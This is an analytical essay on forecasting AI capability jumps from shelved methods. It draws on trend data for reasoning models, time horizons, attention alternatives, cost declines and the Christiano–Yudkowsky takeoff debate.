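Reasoning models are the best candidate for a jump. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training rewards correct final answers, which makes the steps that led to them more likely.

Game programs had used both search and learning for years. Chess programs have always searched ahead before moving, and AI Impacts found that the best programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. Go programs also learned from their own wins and losses. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) had a rating of 3,055 when its network chose moves directly and 5,185 when it also searched ahead.

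Language models were harder to train this way. Every game a Go program plays against itself has a winner, but a weak language model rarely solves a hard problem, so it earns too few rewards to learn from. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on small models levels off far below what larger models reach. Long answers are also expensive because the developer pays for every step the model writes. Meanwhile, developers got better models by training larger ones on more text.

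Cost therefore only partly explains why reasoning was deferred. Language models also had to become good enough for the method to work, much as EUV's light source had to become bright enough. Once the method worked, companies adopted it quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released reasoning models by the end of February 2025. DeepSeek's R1 came five weeks after the full version of o1 and scored three points lower on the index.

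### Jump or change of slope?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves for each of four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data and scored the curve's predictions for the following six months. On three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

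Epoch AI has since published the trend lines for its index, using data up to August 2026. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models gain about 14. When o1-preview came out, the lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The next table compares four record-setting reasoning models with the non-reasoning line, extended beyond February 2025 at the same rate.

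| Model | Released | Index score | Old trend | Years ahead of old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

The lead kept growing after the switch, and by June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extension of the old line. The initial jump accounted for about a quarter of that lead and the steeper slope for the rest. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a model 64 points above the trend, but the best models gained only 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

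Another estimate gives a jump of about the same size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, reports that better software gave developers a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute, that makes about 11.6 a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress at that rate. Reasoning also raised the cost of each answer, so buyers who measured value for money saw a smaller improvement.

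Even this small jump is uncertain. Two separate lines allow for a sudden step and a smooth curve doesn't, but Epoch found that several steadily accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, was also within the range of 127 to 138 that Epoch calculates for the next non-reasoning record at the time. Only the full o1, three months later, was clearly outside it.

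An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which extended the data back to 2021, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Epoch notes that several changes came within a few months of one another, including longer computation at answer time and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the data cannot separate their effects.

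### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software, then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

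According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024, and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger-scale reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

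Individual models do appear to jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, with Opus 4.6, which reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. At the 2025 rate, that increase would have taken five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was three months early. A model ten years ahead at the long-run rate would have a horizon about 170,000 times longer than expected.

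METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is nearly twice the long-run rate.

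The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in or near that easy range, so time horizons probably exaggerate any jump around the arrival of reasoning models.

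Progress may have accelerated a second time. METR estimated that scores on AECI, an index that Anthropic uses, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI assistance probably drove much of the gain, but it found no decisive evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public cannot fully check the reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which let the same effort produce more progress.

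Epoch's public index shows a similar acceleration for Anthropic but not for the industry. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Anthropic started the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it ahead, so some of the acceleration came from catching up. Over the same months, the industry's best scores stayed close to the trend line of 14 points a year.

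### Broad indices and single benchmarks

Scores on individual benchmarks jumped far more than the broad indices did. When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it reported that a reasoning model had solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

Part of that contrast comes from how tests work. Epoch's mathematics index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

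P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose ability rises steadily by one unit a year and every question has a = 3. A model one unit below the questions' difficulty scores 5%, a year later it scores 50%, and after another year 95%. Nothing sudden has happened to ability, but the score goes from nearly nothing to nearly perfect in two years and then stops, because the test is too easy to measure more.

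A broad index smooths out such steps because its questions vary in difficulty, but it still depends on which questions are chosen. The three measures on which Epoch found an acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a small break.

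METR's update also covers work that computers cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no useful evaluations among the new ones that models designed, and that models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even in technical work, forecasts based on Epoch's index and METR's horizons exceed what companies measure on real research tasks, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

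Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no natural unit. Unlike an extra degree Celsius, an extra point on an index need not always represent the same amount, so whether a model was a "big leap" depends on the scale. This objection applies to every figure in years in this section, but it matters less for the ten-year threshold, since both broad measures would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten.

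### An alternative to attention

Attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. Albert Gu and colleagues published an influential version in 2021, and Gu and Tri Dao followed with the language model Mamba in 2023.

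The saving depends on the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, attention costs as much as everything else combined when

number of tokens ≈ 6 × width

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. At a width of 4,096, that is about 25,000 tokens, or 18,000 words. Even a free replacement for attention would only halve the cost at that length, which equals six months of growth in training compute. For shorter texts it would save less. A fixed-size summary also loses details that a model may need later, so the replacement isn't free.

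Engineers have meanwhile made attention faster. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which cuts time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Dao helped invent both FlashAttention and attention's rival.

By 2026 state-space layers were in use as a partial replacement for attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, combines them with fewer attention layers. It scored 143 on Epoch's index, about the same as o1 eighteen months earlier, so the method has not put its adopters ahead on capability. The leading American companies do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how far those companies have adopted similar designs.

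Other methods already in use are bringing the break-even point for replacing attention closer. Mixture-of-experts lowers the cost of the rest of the model, so attention takes a larger share of the total, and reasoning models produce much longer texts, which make attention more expensive. Developers can replace attention a few layers at a time, just as TSMC introduced EUV, so a gradual change is more likely than a sudden one.

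### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers usually test a new method on small models, and some methods look much better on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues set out to measure this. They define a method's gain f(C) so that the new method needs C ÷ f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. In language models, the error above an unavoidable minimum shrinks as a power of the training compute. If the old method's error falls as C^−α and the new one's as C^−β, then

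f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. When the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger, the gain grows for as long as compute does.

The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, these changes and the switch from the older LSTM design, which reads text one token at a time, saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. A forecaster who combines the published gains of many shelved methods this way would overestimate their total effect.

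The researchers then trained models at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The components developed since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. It was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, it was 352-fold for an early transformer. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

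In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues had instead judged changes in these exponents to be negligible. They inferred this from published results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than today's, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

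Mixture-of-experts probably belongs with the transformer, since the studies Forethought cites found that the savings from it grow with compute. Forethought suspects the same of reinforcement learning, but nobody has published a measurement. By contrast, one paper Forethought cites found that removing low-quality text from the training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones.

Small tests can therefore miss a gain, and have done so at least once. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan used fairly small models to work out how developers should divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text, and recommended spending most of it on model size. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally. The two recommendations are almost equivalent at the scales Kaplan's team tested and differ noticeably only in larger models. But the gain missed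 for those two years, a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, equals less than one year of growth in compute.

Unlike methods that were known but too expensive to use, the transformer was practical from the start. Google's researchers trained their best original version in three and a half days on eight processors, and it beat the existing translation systems.

The experiments also suggest how much a cheap test can miss. Forethought reports that the transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, so it grew roughly as the cube root of compute. If a shelved method's advantage grows at that rate, and a test finds it no better than the current method, its gain at full scale is at most

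(full-scale compute ÷ test compute)^(1/3)

A test with a thousandth of the full compute could thus miss a tenfold gain, equal to 1.6 years of growth in training compute, and a test with a millionth could miss a hundredfold gain, equal to 3.3 years. To miss a gain equal to ten years of growth, a test would have to use about 10¹⁸ times less compute than the full training run. Forethought puts the largest runs at around 10²⁶ operations, so such a test would involve about 10⁸ operations, which a phone can do in less than a second. Tests could miss larger gains from a method whose advantage grew much faster than the transformer's, and researchers cannot rule out such a method.

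*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have produced algorithms that suit large models because they knew their compute was growing. If so, researchers with a fixed budget would look for different algorithms. The paper also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would raise capabilities only as fast as companies could build data centres, much as packaging capacity limited the spread of CoWoS.

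## Estimating the chance of a jump from a shelved AI method

Developers have shelved and later adopted only a few AI methods. None of them brought a ten-year jump, but the next one could. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, have argued for years about whether to expect a sudden jump. Much of their disagreement is about how reliably companies find and use valuable ideas.

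### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build it, someone will produce the worse version first. If the product is very valuable, the worse version is valuable too, so it earns money and attracts rivals. By the time anyone can build the best version, others are already selling something close to it. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. But he gives a chance of about one in three to a fast takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives with little warning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

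Yudkowsky agrees that worse versions come first, but he denies that they must be nearly as useful. His example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a chain reaction produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about a 20,000th of its original size and the second has grown 22,000-fold, though an engineer would see almost no difference between the two designs.

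He also doubts that investors would fund the early versions. He compares them to an owner of racing cheetahs looking for ways to make the animals faster. The owner would copy falcons and ignore humans, because intelligence makes an animal faster only once the animal is smart enough to build vehicles. An AI method might likewise look worse than the current one at every scale anyone has tried, and get no funding until somebody scales it up far enough. This resembles deferral for cost, except that nobody knows the break-even point.

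Christiano replies that investors can speculate. He accepts that methods scale differently and that one can arrive dramatically, but he expects people to have invested heavily in that possibility beforehand.

Both men also discuss human evolution, in which a modest change to ape brains eventually led to science and industry. Christiano argues that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so it could leave easy improvements in reasoning unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales suddenly soar when it opens one, but few companies that want profits would go so long without one.

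The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less sure that developers are so thorough. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and pointed out that the field once dismissed neural networks. However, this is a strict standard, because developers could miss several such changes without any being large enough to cause a ten-year jump.

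### The test case of EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of each game, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view, because DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, though MuZero had also reached a higher score. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that an efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much data as EfficientZero to perform as well.

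Christiano guessed that the best programs had become four times as data-efficient in one earlier year and twice as efficient in the next. A fourfold gain after that did not surprise him. On his figures, the past rate averages about 2.8-fold a year, so the logarithmic form of AI Impacts' formula gives

ln 4 ÷ ln 2.8 − 1 ≈ 0.3 years

He suspected that the real gain was larger than fourfold. To reach ten years, it would have had to be about 90,000-fold.

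EfficientZero is also a small example of a shelved idea. Like MuZero, it learned an internal model of the game and used it to search through possible moves. Its main addition was to train that model to predict the program's own representation of the next frame. The researcher Beth Barnes called this "a super obvious thing to do" and recalled people discussing it around 2018. A small academic group had already used similar predictions, but without the search.

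Christiano attributed the gap to the fact that learning Atari games quickly has almost no commercial value, and that the search was hard for academics to program and used more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that powerful AI might also come from a neglected area of research, and asked whether Christiano's view depended on it coming from the mainstream. Christiano agreed that it did, and said that a major AI application based on a clever insight in an uncrowded field would be evidence against his view.

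A forecaster can therefore ask how many capable teams would profit from a method if it worked. Every large AI developer would now profit from a method that makes language models cheaper or better, which favours Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for a method that works only at a scale nobody has paid for. Reasoning models give some support to both views. The training method failed on weak models, but rivals copied it within six months, and the initial jump equaled at most about nine months of progress.

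### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety planning on a view close to Christiano's. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with calendar time. Under this assumption, capabilities could still jump within months if a company used ten times as much computing power for its next model.

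They argue that heavy investment divides research into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any one of them would help, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single large one changes it less.

Their historical evidence is Grace's collection of discontinuities, so it is not independent of the base rates in that study. Their evidence from AI is more useful. One study they cite predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when training compute rose tenfold. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. On single tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance-level accuracy to over 90% correct in one step. In the two they describe, training compute had risen about tenfold or more.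 They concede that researchers often find a smooth measure only after the useful measure has jumped.

Shah and colleagues also list exceptions, several of which apply to shelved methods. They consider it unlikely but possible that a new training technique could follow its own scaling law and be far better than the current one. Some techniques also work only above a certain scale, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning, which does not help small models. But the threshold is only the point where the technique starts to beat answering directly, and average performance rises smoothly through it, as in the break-even argument but with scale in place of price.

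In practice, the exception that worries them is a technique for getting more out of finished models that outsiders could discover and use through ordinary paid access. It would need no new training run or factory, so it could improve every model already on sale within days. A shelved method of this kind would spread much faster than a new design, though developers would also have had many inexpensive chances to find it.

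### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

A chipmaker can learn what a new machine is worth only by buying it, for up to $400 million, and designing a process around it, while an AI researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours or days. AI developers therefore usually know roughly how far a method is from break-even, which makes them less likely to overlook a useful one for long. They could still overlook a method that looks worse in small tests than it would at full scale, because a full-scale test can cost as much as training a leading model.

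Copying is also faster in AI. Intel sold its first processors made with EUV about four years after its rivals, whereas DeepSeek released R1 about six and a half weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1. Quick imitation keeps companies from falling far behind, so their catch-up jumps are small. But it also means that every developer may adopt a good method in the same few months, whereas slow adoption made progress in American steelmaking more gradual.

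Competition among AI developers reduces the reward for waiting to invest. Only three companies make the most advanced processors and only one sells EUV machines, whereas at least half a dozen developers train strong language models. In Grenadier's models, firms with more rivals invest closer to the break-even point.

Secrecy makes AI harder to forecast than chipmaking. ASML publishes the speed of its machines and the names of many customers. The leading American AI companies keep their best designs secret, so a method that outsiders consider shelved may have been in use for a year. AI also has no equivalent of the chip industry's roadmap, which listed candidate technologies and their expected dates up to 15 years ahead. Without one, forecasters have less warning, but companies are less likely to hold back several methods and release them together, because they cannot predict one another's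 plans.

### How long a cost barrier lasts

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a small OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. A method that is ten times too expensive would become affordable at that rate in

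ln 10 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years

or about 11 months.

Other estimates are lower. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the full analysis behind the 13-fold figure, covering five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The annual fall in price is 75-fold when models first reach a score and 4.7-fold two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, of which about threefold came from better algorithms. For training, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

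Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data shifted it by 0.49 log points a year.

| Measure | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold barrier to close |
|---|---|---|
| Newly reached scores (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 6 months |
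| Average for a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Cost of running benchmarks (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Scores reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Prices adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 3.2 years |

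Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models write much more text. By that measure, the cost barrier would not shrink.

The 13-fold figure already includes some gains from adopting methods that were once too expensive. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress to include mixture-of-experts and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Adding the next such method's gain to the trend would therefore count it twice. The figure also includes falling profit margins, which can lower prices suddenly without any new technology. In one range of scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition.

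The trend also applies only when the barrier is a fixed sum of money. If a method costs $10 a task and customers will pay $1, falling prices close the gap. But if the barrier is that the method costs ten times as much as the current one, cheaper chips lower both costs by the same proportion and the tenfold gap remains. It closes only if the shelved method gets cheaper faster than the current one. If the shelved method became 13 times cheaper each year and the current one 6.5 times cheaper, the gap would halve yearly and take 3.3 years to close.

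Rapid progress also limits the size of the jump from a late switch. Suppose the current method becomes 13 times cheaper each year and the shelved one would become 169 times cheaper, twice the rate on a logarithmic scale. Each year of delay past break-even then adds one year of progress at the current method's rate to the jump, so developers would have to overlook the shelved method for ten years after break-even to cause a ten-year discontinuity.

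### Many shelved methods at once

AI agents could bring many shelved methods into use at the same time by reducing the labour needed to test them. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October the agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

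Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. A shelved architecture usually needs new code of that kind before anyone can sell it, so agents may speed up the discovery that a method works more than its adoption.

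Tests also need computing power, which agents do not make cheaper. If labour is half the cost of testing an idea, free labour doubles the number of tests a company can afford, but if labour is a fifth of the cost, the number rises by only 25%. Agents are not free either, since some of OpenAI's researchers use $23,000 worth of them a day. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), cautions that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

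Even a large backlog would cause a fairly small jump. Suppose agents helped developers find and adopt three years' worth of software gains in one year. At the 2.8-fold yearly rate given earlier, the extra two years' worth would be a factor of 7.8. Software and training compute together improve about 11.6-fold a year, so the jump would equal

ln 7.8 ÷ ln 11.6 ≈ 0.8 years

of total progress. For a ten-year jump, developers would have to find about 24 extra years' worth, and more if the gains overlapped.

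A lasting increase in the pace of research is more plausible than a single burst. Better models make better agents, which find further improvements, so progress could keep accelerating. Shah and colleagues expect that progress from expert-level automated research could look like a large jump over time but would still be smooth relative to the amount of research done. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so evidence of such a speedup may arrive late.

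### Models that companies hold back

A company may also delay a finished model because it considers the model unsafe. Falling prices don't help predict when it will release such a model, as they do for one deferred for cost. OpenAI says that its people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

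Such delays can make a company's public models improve suddenly while progress inside the company stays smooth. Suppose a company's best model gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the recent rate for leading models, but the company releases nothing for nine months. The next release then scores 10.5 points higher than the last. AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero, but users would still see a sudden improvement.

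The formula can also give a large value. If companies released only slightly better models for several years, the public record might gain one point a year while their internal models gained 14, so the gap would grow by 13 points a year. Releasing the best internal model after one year would then count as 13 years of progress at the public rate. No shelved method would have caused the jump, and a forecaster could detect this by dating each model from the end of its training instead of its release, if companies disclosed those dates.

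### A procedure for a single method

Five questions cover most of what a forecaster needs to know about a shelved method:

1. Why do developers not use it? If the reason is cost, prices give some warning. If it is unreliable, neglected or held back for safety, they give little.
2. How far is it from break-even, and is the gap closing? The gap should be relative to the current method, which also improves.
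3. Can developers adopt it in parts? Partial adoption spreads the gain over time.
4. Which metric would it change? A narrow benchmark can jump while a broad index barely moves.
5. Who could pay for it now? One rich buyer can set a record long before a method is good value. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. At a 13-fold yearly fall, that performance would cost $1 a task about three years later.

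Replacing attention with state-space layers, described earlier, is a useful test case for this. Cost and loss of detail both hold the method back, but it has not been neglected, since Nvidia and others already use it in part.

The saving from replacing attention depends on the length of the text. For a model of the size considered earlier, attention accounts for half the computation at about 25,000 tokens. A replacement that worked as well as attention and needed no computation would cut the total about 5-fold for a text of 100,000 tokens and about 42-fold for a million tokens. If costs fall 13-fold a year, these savings equal 8 and 17 months of progress. If developers kept attention in a tenth of the layers, the saving at a million tokens would be only about 8-fold, or 10 months of progress.

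Because developers can switch gradually, most of the saving should arrive in stages. It would appear mainly in the price of handling very long texts. A benchmark that requires a model to read a million tokens could improve abruptly, but a broad index contains few such tasks. Almost any large developer could pay for a full-scale trial now, and none has published a success. This is only weak evidence that the method is not yet better overall, because a successful company might not announce it.

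The probabilities below are illustrative judgements about the period to the end of 2031. Another forecaster could reasonably halve or double most of them.

| Event | If leading models replace most attention layers | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models replace most attention layers | – | 40% |
| Price of million-token texts gets a year or more ahead of its trend in one step | 15% | 6% |
| A broad capability index gets a year or more ahead of its trend in one step | 5% | 2% |
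| A broad capability index gets ten years or more ahead in one step | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The 15% is low because only a nearly complete switch, made all at once, would save enough. The last row is not zero because the arithmetic covers only cost, and a model that could use much longer texts might gain unforeseen abilities. A controlled experiment in which the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, would be a good reason to raise all the figures.

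The chance of a jump grows with the number of shelved methods. If fifty methods had the same odds as this one and succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would put a broad index a year ahead, and a 2% chance of a ten-year jump. Both figures are probably too high, because few shelved methods are as promising as this one and many are rival solutions to the same problem.
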